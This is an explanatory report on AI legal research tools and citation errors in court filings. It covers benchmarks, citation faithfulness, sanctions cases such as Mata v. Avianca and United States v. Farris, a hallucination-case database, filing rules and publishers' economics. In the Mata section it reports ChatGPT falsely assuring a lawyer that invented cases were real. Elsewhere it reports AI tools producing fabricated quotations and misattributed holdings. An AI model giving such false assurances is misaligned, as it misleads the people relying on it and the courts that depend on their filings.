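*VLAIR*, a benchmark from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tests tools that lawyers can buy. In July 2025 it tested three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT, which searched the web by default, on 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Blind graders gave half of the weight to accuracy, 40% to the quality of the sources and 10% to presentation. Overall, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products, at about 80%, but scored six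 points lower on sources.

Westlaw and LexisNexis are absent from Vals AI's legal research report, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Each question came with an instruction about which jurisdiction to search, so the tools had less to do when checking whether a source applied. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving several jurisdictions.

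Evidence about newer versions of the Lexis and Westlaw tools is more anecdotal. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking about temporary insanity in Missouri and getting a reasonable-sounding answer that cited a case that didn't say what the tool claimed. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which someone copied statements of law from one of Westlaw's AI tools into court papers and admitted not checking them.

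### Does the citation show where the claim came from?

A model may write a sentence from its training or from a different passage, and the system may attach the cited source afterwards, though readers tend to assume that the sentence came from that source. A citation is faithful if the source it names shaped the claim. Faithfulness is separate from support, because a source can support a claim it did not shape.

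The most direct evidence comes from Westlaw in 2024, when Magesh and colleagues asked it about the equity clean-up doctrine. This doctrine lets certain courts decide a whole dispute once they have jurisdiction over part of it. The answer gave the general rule with a proper citation, then added an exception with no citation. The exception's wording appeared in a Missouri decision among the search results, but the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on the same point. The researchers saw this pattern in many answers. They suggest that the system may write the text first, then add citations in a second pass and leave out any case with a red KeyCite flag.

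If this explanation is right, the citator removed the citation but left the claim, so the reader lost the only clue that the claim was bad law. The explanation is a guess, because Thomson Reuters doesn't publish the software's design, and the observation doesn't show how often citations are unfaithful. A provenance log of the kind W3C describes wouldn't settle the matter if it recorded only which passages entered the prompt.

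Someone who controls the prompt could test whether the model's answer came from the passage it cites. Suppose a tester changes "30 days" to "45 days" in the passage from the 2012 decision. If the model still answers 30 and cites the altered passage, the number came from somewhere else. If the answer changes to 45, the passage shaped it. Customers of a commercial tool usually can't run this test because they can't edit the passages the model receives.

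Faithfulness hardly matters to a lawyer who opens every source. Lawyers often remember a rule first and look for authority afterwards, and no judge objects if the authority supports the rule. Faithfulness matters more to a reader who treats the presence of a citation as a sign that the claim is sound. If the second pass always attaches the most similar passage, it will attach one to false claims as readily as to true ones. In Goldman's terms, such a citation is a non-discriminating reflector and adds no evidence. It is informative only if the matching step can fail and leave the sentence without a source.

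### What retrieval does better than a citator or an index

A searcher needs a known case to use a citator and the right heading to use an index such as the Key Number System. The tenant with the taped note has neither, but can describe the problem to a retrieval system in their own words. Vector search can then connect "taped to my door" with opinions about "posting".

The 2026 study gives this advantage only mixed support. On the 35 civil code questions written from an ordinary citizen's point of view, Mixtral made unsupported claims in 71.4% of its answers with keyword search and 0% with vector search. On the 20 such questions about the GDPR, the rates were 0% with keyword search and 25% with vector search.

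A model with retrieval can also correct a mistaken premise in the question. Drawing on a 2010 Supreme Court case, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI whether a six-year time limit applied to a type of retaliation claim. Congress had since changed the statute. The answer explained the mistake and cited the updated section. A citator entry for the 2010 case would have left the researcher to work out how the change affected the question.

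None of these studies compares a retrieval system directly with a citator or an index. The nearest evidence is the Vals AI test, in which lawyers could use any research tool without generative AI, which would have included citators and indexes. The AI products did better than the lawyers on 150 of the 200 questions, by an average of 31 points. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, which Vals AI attributes to context and judgement.

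Retrieval is weaker when the task is to find everything. A citator aims at a complete list, while a retrieval system gives the model only the few passages that ranked highest. Surveys of the law in all fifty states need the complete set, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes LexisNexis advertising such surveys "in minutes". When the Vals AI test included one, Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers answered correctly but cited only a handful of public sources.

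## What do the court cases show about which checks failed?

A judge who suspects that a citation is false can make the lawyer explain, sometimes under oath, how it got into the brief. Court orders therefore contain details that tests of AI tools lack, such as who drafted the text, which program they used, and who noticed the error. In the first famous case, the cited decisions didn't exist, while in the prominent federal cases of 2026 discussed below, most were real but didn't contain what the lawyers attributed to them.

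### Invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline over an injury, and Avianca asked Judge Castel to dismiss the suit. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research the response. The lawyers said their limited research subscription made it hard to find federal precedents, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI errors.

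The lawyer tried to check the results. Castel's opinion reproduces an exchange in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis. This was almost worthless as evidence because it came from the program that had written the citations. But searching for *Varghese* by name in either database the reply mentioned would have shown that there was no such decision.

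Avianca's lawyers ran that kind of check, and their brief of March 15, 2023 questioned whether the cases existed. On April 11 and 12, Castel ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies. The passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also written, and didn't begin to admit the truth until May 25. Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that the record "would look quite different" if they had told the truth after Avianca's brief or his first orders. He found the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, so the $5,000 penalty was as much for what they did after the warning as for their original brief.

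Castel also made them write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion. One was Patrick Higginbotham, whom ChatGPT had listed on the *Varghese* panel. He belongs to one federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, but sometimes sits on another, the Eleventh, which had supposedly decided *Varghese*, so even a reader who knew the judges might have found the panel believable.

The passenger lost, though probably not because of ChatGPT. Castel dismissed the suit the same day because the passenger had missed the filing deadline.

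### Invented quotations from real cases

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal court in Kentucky, then appealed the trial judge's decision to increase his offence level by two for a leadership role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed two briefs. The three appeals judges became suspicious when they saw the first one's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI assistant that Thomson Reuters sells with Westlaw.

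In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit judges read further and found three quotations in the first brief that don't appear in the sources it named. Those sources were the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and two genuine Sixth Circuit decisions, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*.

The brief also misdescribed both decisions. Howe told the judges that their court had reversed a similar increase in *Washington*, but it had upheld the increase. That ruling is on pages 983 and 984, and the brief cited page 985 for its invented quotation, so anyone who had turned to the cited page and read back a little would have found both errors. In *Anthony* the court did set the increase aside, but only because of how the trial court had applied the counting rule for it. According to the invented quotation from *Anthony*, there was no evidence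 that Anthony had directed or supervised anyone, but he had conceded that he did.

Of the seven checks, these citations pass the existence and identity checks but fail those for quotation and support. A citator doesn't help with such errors. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case can pass a KeyCite search without supporting the claim.

On February 23, 2026, the judges ordered Howe to file a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority he had cited and to explain any differences. He admitted everything and said that a staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft that he then worked on for six hours. They prepared the second brief the same way. Howe told the court that he was unfamiliar with the program and had never been disciplined in his 40-year career.

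The judges removed Howe, refused him payment for the appeal, and sent their opinion to lawyer disciplinary officials. They also locked his briefs and ordered a new schedule with a new lawyer. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, therefore had to wait longer for a ruling on his sentence.

Before concluding that the quotations were invented, the judges searched other relevant authorities for the same or similar words and found none. That step matters because people also make ordinary citation mistakes, even in orders about false citations. The Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian*, discussed below, cites page 151 of *Mata*, which begins on page 443. A federal judge in North Carolina cited Farris's own case at volume 170 of the Federal Reporter, fourth series, while UNC Law Library gives volume 171, and both give page 920. At least one of them is wrong, but the case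 is real and a reader could find it by name. Software that compared citations with a database would flag such slips along with the inventions, and a person would have to tell them apart.

### Sound arguments with false citations

Derence Fivehouse sued the Department of Defense over a change in which medicines are covered by TRICARE, the military health programme. He asked the court to add documents to the official record of the decision. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer, filed a brief opposing the request, and Fivehouse replied that it contained invented quotations and misdescribed several cases. Magistrate Judge Numbers looked up the cases and agreed with Fivehouse.

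The table shows some of the errors that Numbers lists in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. All three decisions are real.

| Decision | What Renfer attributed to it | What Numbers found |
|---|---|---|
| *Ohio Valley* | A quotation that review "is limited to" the agency's record | A similar sentence that says "typically limited", followed by an exception for environmental cases |
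| *Ohio Valley* | The phrases "mere allegations" and "must have considered" | Neither phrase, and no discussion of the subject |
| *Dow AgroSciences* | A ruling that refused extra evidence | No such ruling |
| *Sierra Club* | A rule stated on pages 295 and 296 | No such rule, and the opinion ends on page 295 |

The error in the first row would be the easiest to miss. The misquotation is close to the real sentence but leaves out "typically", which turns a general rule into an absolute one. A checker would have to compare the two word by word to notice.

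Renfer first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, without mentioning AI. When Numbers went through the errors with him at a hearing on March 10, 2026, Renfer admitted that he had panicked and used AI to catch up, saying he had accidentally saved another document over his draft. He said he discovered the loss on December 22, 2025, and he filed the brief the next day, a week before it was due. Numbers didn't believe this account and found that Renfer had knowingly filed false material. News reports said the Justice Department fired Renfer the day after the hearing. Numbers limited the court's penalty to a public reprimand.

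Numbers mentions no harm to the Defense Department's case beyond a change of lawyer. Fivehouse and the court had to do the work of finding the errors. Numbers concluded that the legal arguments in the brief were valid, although the citations for them were false. In the notation of Taranukhin and Shwartz, the claim c was sound, but the cited authority a didn't support it, so W(c, a, k) failed. Someone who checked only whether Renfer's statements of law were right would have approved them.

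In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) describes another appeal that succeeded despite false citations. A trial judge had ordered a lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, and his firm to pay about $33,000 of his opponents' legal fees for bringing a poorly investigated lawsuit. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the firm, wrote the reply brief in his appeal. The appeal judges found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in it. One was that the court in *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a penalty, when it had affirmed one. The judges still set aside the order against Jaffer in January 2026, because he deserved a better chance to defend his investigation and the trial judge had misapplied one of the rules. Six weeks later they fined Hersh $2,500.

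Two of Hersh's errors concerned the lawsuit itself. She attributed an invented quotation to her opponent's brief, and she wrote that nobody had served a formal motion for sanctions when her opponent had. Even a well-edited collection of published opinions can't expose errors like these, because the evidence is in the court's file.

Hersh blamed the false quotations on "publicly available versions" of the cases and named several databases. The judges read the case summaries on the free sites CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and didn't find the quotations. Google Scholar, another source she named, has no summaries. The other two, Casetext and vLex, are AI products, so the judges called her explanation misleading. With a provenance record of the passages she retrieved, the judges could have answered their questions in a few minutes.

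The newest example also involves a Westlaw product. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, which a federal court in New York ruled on in October 2026, the person who wrote some of the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. As in *Farris*, the missing step was the support check, but this case is much weaker evidence. *Commit or Abstain?* describes it in one sentence and omits who noticed the problem, which propositions were wrong and what the client lost.

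### Who notices

Opponents noticed the false citations in *Mata* and *Fivehouse*, and judges noticed them in *Farris* and *Fletcher*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that opposing lawyers often point out invented cases and judges sometimes discover them. One Texas judge penalised a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied.

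Some judges now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. In a January 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), a judge describes finding eight faulty authorities in a motion, then delaying his response to see what the opposing lawyers would do. Some of the eight didn't support the point they were cited for, some came from the wrong jurisdiction, and some were quoted inaccurately. The wrong-jurisdiction citations are a rare recorded failure of the applicability check. Other judges have criticised lawyers for failing to notice fake citations in their opponents' papers, according to an ABA Journal article that Currier (2026) quotes.

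This safeguard depends on an opponent with the time and money to read every cited case. Judge Numbers asked what would have happened in *Fivehouse* if nobody had noticed. He warned that some judges can't check every citation, some clients can't pay a lawyer to do it, and a ruling based on invented authority could deny the losing side a fair process.

A lawyer's false citations can harm the client even when a judge catches them. A New York judge decided to enter judgment against a client after the client's lawyer repeatedly made false citations, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026).

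### What the database counts

Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, started his database in 2025 because he found little data on how often these errors reach courts. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods. He also includes a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, which he calls a judgement call.

| Date | Decisions in the database |
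|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 19, 2026 | 2,203 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The total tripled in less than ten months, partly because Charlotin added older decisions. He had found 712 matters by late December. Of the 2,203 listed in October, 1,264 were from 2026 and 939 were from earlier years, so he must have added more than 200 older ones since then.

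In 933 of the October matters (42%), someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. Many of these probably involved invented cases too, since a matter can contain several kinds of error. Charlotin's entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

People without lawyers account for most of the American entries. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in mid-October, of which 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. Self-represented litigants made up 60% of these two groups, up from 58% a year earlier, when Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, counted 160 self-represented and 114 lawyer cases in the same database. Lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.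 Worldwide, more than 800 entries involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

Of the 129 law firms and offices Pfefferkorn also looked up, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. She notes that small practices dominate the profession, so these shares don't show that small firms make more errors per brief. Comparing tools is just as difficult, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with each tool and filed without errors. By Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

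The same problem prevents anyone from turning the total into an error rate, because the database, like the publishers' warning notices, covers only errors that courts noticed and discussed. Roughly,

D = F × n × w × c

where D is the number of decisions in the database, F is the number of faulty filings, n is the share that somebody notices, w is the share of those that a judge writes about, and c is the share of those decisions that Charlotin finds. Only D is known. If the three shares multiply to 10%, the 2,334 decisions represent about 23,000 faulty filings, and if they multiply to 1%, about 233,000.

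Courts probably record a larger share of some kinds of error than of others, which distorts the mix of errors in the database as well as the total. Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs with invented cases and 400 with misdescribed real ones. If courts record 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, the database will list 80 of each, although misdescribed cases were four times as common. The database also leaves out errors that people made without AI, so it doesn't show how often lawyers misdescribed cases before they had it.

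*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares the number of documented American cases with the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, a ratio of about one in 41,000. Clio warns that this leaves out errors that nobody caught. The 40 million must also include many lawsuits in which nobody used AI or filed a legal argument, so the ratio isn't the chance of an error in a brief that a lawyer drafts with AI.

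Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the number of new decisions is falling. By late November, Charlotin had recorded 462 decisions from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth. He credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline, and he doesn't consider the total large.

Part of the decline will probably disappear as he adds older decisions. In October he had 1,264 decisions from the whole of 2026, but by late November he had 1,273 from the first three quarters. Some of the rest may come from a shift towards errors that are harder to notice. Elrod wrote in February that false quotations and false statements about real cases now often replace invented cases, which are easier to recognise. If so, n has fallen, and D could drop while F stayed the same.

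Other trackers can be less careful about what they include. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) describes a December 4, 2026 decision in which the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted she hadn't checked enough but denied using AI to write that part of the brief, and the court didn't determine where the citations came from. A commercial incident tracker accurately summarised her denial but still listed generative AI as the system involved.

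### Rules for filings

American courts already had rules against false citations. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a reasonable argument for changing it. Castel applied this standard in *Mata*, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

Rule 11 works less well when the cited case is real. Because Renfer's legal contentions were valid, Numbers found the rule a poor fit and relied instead on the court's inherent authority to punish abuse of its process. His order attributes the quoted words to Rule 11(b)(3), but they are in Rule 11(b)(2). This is another ordinary error that a checker has to distinguish from an invention.

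After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its text for accuracy. The court received thirteen comments, many arguing that existing rules already required accuracy. It dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website. In *Fletcher*, Elrod defended that choice and wrote that the existing rules are "well equipped to handle these types of cases".

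The existing rules are enough for punishment, since the judges in *Fletcher* easily found one that applied. It is less clear that they prevent errors, and Elrod herself wrote that the problem was getting worse. But a certificate might not have prevented the errors either. In June 2025, after another court had criticised her conduct, Hersh swore that her firm had taken steps to improve its diligence and candour. About three months later she filed the brief with the 16 invented quotations.

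Several states have chosen more specific wording. The table compares the rules and proposals with the seven checks.

| Rule | Status | What the signer vouches for | Checks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | In force | The legal contentions have a basis in existing law | The argument as a whole, not each citation |
| Fifth Circuit proposal | Dropped | No AI use, or a person checked the AI text | Unspecified, and only for AI text |
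| Florida | Amended in May 2026 | The authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Existence, identity and probably quotation |
| Texas | Preliminary approval on June 26, 2026 | Citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated | Existence, quotation and part of support |
| California State Bar | Comments closed on August 6, 2026; not adopted by October | Cited authorities exist and are accurate | Existence, identity and possibly quotation and support |

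UNC Law Library quotes the Florida wording, and *Commit or Abstain?* describes the Texas and California proposals. The Texas proposal comes closest to covering the errors in *Farris*, because it mentions quotations and holdings. Even under that proposal, a lawyer could argue that a distorted holding isn't a fabricated one.

None of the three states' wordings expressly requires lawyers to check whether a decision is still good law. A lawyer who accurately quotes an overruled case could satisfy the Florida and Texas wording, although the error might still violate Rule 11 in federal court. Hicks mentions tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside.

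Since September 2025, California has also required its own courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address false output, because judges and their staff make these errors too. In 2025 the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings.

Among the American lawyer entries with a dollar amount, Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. These amounts include payments for opponents' legal costs. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries. California's State Bar took disciplinary action against three lawyers in April 2026, according to California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026). Two face formal charges, and the third accepted conditions that include a short suspension.

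Judges consistently treat lawyers better when they admit an error early. A public defender in North Carolina who reported her own invented cases only had to file a corrected document. In *Couvrette*, the judge found that it was a cover-up to delete the fake cases but keep the statements of law that depended on them. Magesh and colleagues observed a similar problem in Westlaw's AI tool, which sometimes gave a rule from an overruled case without citing the case.

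### Access to a database and use of it

Access to legal databases does not always prevent such errors. The lawyers in *Mata* blamed poor access, but in *Farris*, Howe's firm had bought an AI assistant from the publisher of Westlaw, and the judges expected him to be able to get the opinions from Westlaw or LexisNexis. He spent six hours on the draft, which contained three quotations that needed checking. The judges warned that the risk of error remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The Westlaw name may have made Howe less careful, but he told the judges only that he didn't know the program well.

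Lack of access doesn't explain the other 2026 cases either. Hersh named free sites that carry court opinions. Renfer worked in a federal prosecutor's office, which presumably subscribes to at least one of the commercial services. A lawyer can find most of the errors in *Farris*, *Fletcher* and *Fivehouse* by looking for the quoted words or the claimed ruling in a basic copy of the cited opinion.

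Self-represented litigants can look up a citation on CourtListener for free, which would catch many invented cases. But to check whether a real decision supports their argument, they have to read the opinion without legal training, and a Westlaw subscription wouldn't solve that problem.

These cases can't show how much access to legal databases helps. If a lawyer uses Westlaw to find an invented quotation and deletes it before filing, no judge writes an order about it, so the case never enters Charlotin's database. Small firms are probably less likely to pay for subscriptions, so Pfefferkorn's finding that 90% of the firms were small fits the idea that subscriptions prevent errors. It fits equally well with the idea that small firms make more errors because they have fewer people to check a draft. Separating the two explanations would require checking random samples of briefs from firms with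 and without subscriptions, including briefs nobody complained about.

Lawyers who have access still need to spend time reading, and courts have started to say so. AEI, a think tank in Washington, highlights six steps that the judges in *Farris* suggest to lawyers who use AI. Only one, reviewing and validating the output, would have caught Howe's errors. The others concern matters such as confidentiality, billing and firm policies. The head of Renfer's office was more specific in a memo of March 4, 2026, six days before the *Fivehouse* hearing, which told his staff to verify each quotation and proposition personally, "with your eyes in an actual case or law or other valid source".

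## Are curated services declining, and which checks would go with them?

Curated legal services are not shrinking, judging by revenue. Thomson Reuters (2026), the owner of Westlaw, reported on November 3 that its third-quarter revenue rose 10% from a year earlier to $1.83 billion. Revenue in its legal division rose 9% to $788 million. But printed law books are slowly losing sales, and a well-known free reference work closed in 2026.

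### Legal publishers

Thomson Reuters (2026) reported in its August results that about 97% of the legal division's revenue was recurring, mostly from subscriptions. The company credited Westlaw and its AI assistant, CoCounsel, with most of the growth. But revenue doesn't show how much a publisher spends on editing. A company could earn more from an AI assistant while employing fewer people to write headnotes.

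Investors were less confident early in the year. Thomson Reuters shares fell sharply in the week that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched plug-ins that could automate legal work, according to Computing's *Frankly we're a bit lucky*. Kirsty Roth, the publisher's chief technology officer, attributed this mostly to market jitters. The fall shows that investors feared a decline, but not that one had begun. Revenue has grown since then, but that doesn't prove the investors wrong, because customers with long subscriptions can't leave at once.

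In July 2026 Thomson Reuters announced engineering job cuts. The company said they would affect "a small number of roles", but an employee who attended the staff meeting put the number at up to 500, according to a Reuters story cited in Roush's *Thomson Reuters is cutting some jobs* (2026). Cutting 500 jobs would remove about 1.8% of the company's 27,100 staff, or 5.3% of the 9,400 in operations and technology. Thomson Reuters also plans to hire more than 250 engineers over two years, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters is cutting engineers and hiring AI-native ones* (2026).

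Neither account mentions editors. The company's counts of attorney-editors don't help, because they cover different products. Roth told Computing that AI had not yet led to job losses at the company, though she expected harder questions about this at some point. The fear that publishers will cut editors is reasonable, but no publicly available number shows that they have.

Printed law is declining. Thomson Reuters's print revenue fell 3% in the second quarter, to $111 million, because the company shipped fewer books. On October 1 it sold 51% of the print business for about $500 million to accounts advised by the investment firm KKR, but kept Westlaw. The print business probably includes the bound reporters that at least 27 state high courts, by Martin's count, still treat as the official version of their decisions. If so, investors now hold a majority of the business that prints the official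 text of much American case law.

### The end of the World Factbook

General reference has a clearer case of a service that stopped. On February 4, 2026, the US Central Intelligence Agency announced that *The World Factbook*, its free guide to the world's countries, "has sunset". CIA's *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell* traces the book from a classified edition in 1962, through an unclassified one in 1971, to a website that opened in 1997 and drew millions of views a year. The agency gave no reason for closing it, and the announcement doesn't connect the closure to AI. Since the Factbook was free, a loss of subscribers can't have been the cause.

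Yegor Tkachenko built a replacement, *World Factbook (Recreation)*, with help from Claude, using public data from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the World Health Organization and other bodies. Most of the underlying numbers were therefore still available after the closure, and software made them easy to gather again. Tkachenko offers the recreation as is, without warranty.

The recreated site still depends on the statisticians who compile and correct those numbers. It can't replace an institution that decided which figure to print when two sources disagreed, and that readers could hold responsible for the choice. Someone who quotes the last edition in 2030 may also quote it accurately and cite a real source, but give a population figure that the agency hasn't updated for four years.

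### A lawyer who gave up his subscription

A lawyer can lose access to a curated service even while its publisher prospers. The New York client that lost a case because of its lawyer's repeated false citations was Affable Avenue, which the toy company Flycatcher had sued for trademark infringement. In June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, asked the court to dismiss the suit in a brief that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real ones. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed the errors and wrote to Feldman.

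Feldman replied that he had collected some of the cases through Casetext, a research service. Thomson Reuters had bought Casetext and merged it into Westlaw, and he had dropped his subscription because of the "prohibitive cost". As a result, he wrote, he couldn't verify certain citations.

Failla rejected this excuse in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, an opinion of February 5, 2026. When the judge questioned him under oath, Feldman said that for large filings he would go to a bar association library and use its public Westlaw or Lexis account, but this time he hadn't had time. He had searched with Google and with vLex, a cheaper service available through the state bar association. Then he put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, including a citation checker from Paxton AI, and never checked the citations himself. Failla wrote that Feldman shouldn't have used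 any citation he couldn't verify.

She also believed only one of his explanations for where the false citations came from, that an AI program had invented them. The lost subscription could therefore explain at most why he didn't catch them, and even that is doubtful. Before the hearing, Feldman filed another brief that cited two decisions in *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, one from the trial court and one on appeal, with volume and page numbers for each. Neither decision exists. One set of numbers leads to a criminal appeal and the other to a dispute about pet stores.

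Feldman then complained that not everyone has access to the "walled garden[s]" of Westlaw and Lexis. Failla called this technically true but a red herring. The case Feldman meant, *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender*, is a published decision of New York's highest court, and several papers in the lawsuit had already cited it correctly, including one of his own. In his defense, he submitted a screenshot of a search on Google Scholar, which is free, and the correct case was the first result.

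Failla struck Affable's filings and entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments. Damages will be settled later. She chose this penalty because Feldman had filed false citations three times, twice after warnings, and had given evasive answers about them. She also counted his access to Westlaw and Lexis against him. Clients are bound by what their lawyers do, so Feldman's fault was no defence for Affable.

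Her reasoning depends partly on having a library that pays for the databases. A lawyer without such a library nearby would have a better excuse for not checking a decision that only Westlaw carries, but the rule against citing it unread would still apply.

### CourtListener and CanLII

Feldman's complaint about access has some truth in it, because the free American sources have gaps. CourtListener is a useful example.

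CourtListener has no information on whether a decision is still good law, and its coverage is incomplete. When Liu and colleagues tested citation-checking software, CourtListener lookups returned nothing for 132 genuine citations in their test set, though wider searches found some of them. Of the opinions the software retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Those opinions were fetched to check one set of test excerpts, so the share may be different for the whole collection.

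Commercial publishers created the page numbers, so a free copy from a court's website usually doesn't have them. A reader can still search the text for a quotation, but can't confirm that it is on page 985. PACER, the official federal court records system, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial services can charge up to $100 for a single query.

CanLII, a nonprofit of the Federation of Law Societies of Canada, gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, and its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In a 2025 decision, Ontario's human rights tribunal wrote that checking whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues point out that an American court couldn't reasonably assume the check is that easy. The tribunal's decision, 2025 HRTO 2715, has a neutral citation and numbered paragraphs,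 so it avoids the page-number problem.

The tribunal's remark is only about whether a case exists. A Canadian litigant who finds the case on CanLII still has to read it and decide whether it supports the argument.

### Who performs each check, and what could replace them

| Check | Who performs it today | Free substitute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Publishers, by collecting opinions from courts; then the lawyer | Lookup on CourtListener or Google Scholar | Full coverage, so a failed search proves little |
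| Identity | Publishers, by linking citations; then the lawyer | The same lookup, comparing the names | Decisions known only by a Westlaw or Lexis number |
| Quotation | The lawyer, an opponent or a law clerk | A word search in a free copy | Page numbers, and sometimes the text |
| Support | The lawyer, then the opponent and the judge, with headnotes as a guide | Reading the whole opinion | Headnotes, time and legal training |
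| Applicability | The lawyer and the judge | Reading court rules and statutes online | Someone to match the rule to the facts |
| Currency | Citator editors, then the lawyer | Searching for later opinions that cite the case | Treatment labels |
| Weight | The lawyer and the judge, with some help from publishers' notices | Reading the whole opinion | Legal training |

If the publishers disappeared, the currency check would be the hardest to replace. Lawyers already do much of the other work themselves, or could do it more slowly with a free copy. Suppose 300 later opinions cite *Archer v. Bell*, the invented case about a landlord's notice. Without treatment labels, a lawyer who spent five minutes on each would need 25 hours to be sure of finding the one that partly overruled it. Few clients would pay for that, so most lawyers would read a sample and might miss it.

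Lawyers would also take longer to find support, because without headnotes they would have to search long opinions for the relevant passage. Losing the Key Number System would hurt anyone who doesn't yet have a case to start from, though vector search could make up for part of the loss.

Losing just one of the two large publishers would also do some damage, because lawyers can compare two collections only if two companies pay to build them. After Thomson Reuters's software dropped words from opinions, LexisNexis still had correct copies.

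### Who pays for editing

Editing is mostly a fixed cost, since a headnote takes as long to write for ten readers as for ten thousand. If a publisher spends $100 million a year on editing and has 200,000 subscribers, each has to contribute $500 on average. If 80,000 of them switch to a cheap chatbot, the rest have to contribute about $833 each. A price rise on that scale would drive more of them away.

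Thomson Reuters is far from that point. In the second quarter of 2026, its legal division had revenue of $772 million and adjusted earnings of $371 million, a margin of 48.1%. With a third less revenue and the same costs, its adjusted earnings would still have been about $114 million. Adjusted earnings leave out interest, tax and the cost of software written off over several years, so the real margin is smaller, but the division can clearly afford its editors.

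Subscribers can't easily see the quality of a service's editing. A lawyer who relies on a wrong citator label may never find out it was wrong. Independent tests could reveal a decline, but the last large one appears to be Hellyer's, from 2018. A publisher could therefore save money on editing for years before its customers reacted.

The AI products give publishers a reason to keep paying for curation. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced a new version of CoCounsel Legal in August that drafts briefs using Westlaw, its KeyCite citator and Practical Law, the company's guides for lawyers. One feature, Deep Research Verify, checks whether a cited source supports a statement, which none of the publishers' traditional editorial steps does. These are the company's own descriptions, and they include no error rates. The software is built on Anthropic's tools, and customers can also use CoCounsel from inside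 Claude. Anthropic is therefore both a supplier and a sales channel for Thomson Reuters, whose shares fell when Anthropic released its plug-ins.

Roth also told Computing that the company's AI rests on "assets that competitors simply don't have". If so, the editors' work is worth more to the company now than when only lawyers read it. That work could lose value, though, if models become good enough at reading raw opinions that headnotes no longer improve the answers.

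When a lawyer doesn't check a citation before filing, other people have to do it afterwards. Liu and colleagues cite a series of rulings in which judges describe opponents, law clerks and judges as badly placed for this work. In *Flycatcher*, Feldman asked MacMull to run a check on the corrected brief for him, and MacMull refused. Failla later allowed MacMull to apply for his fees, so the side that caused the cost may have to pay some of it, but a court can't recover its own time in the same way.

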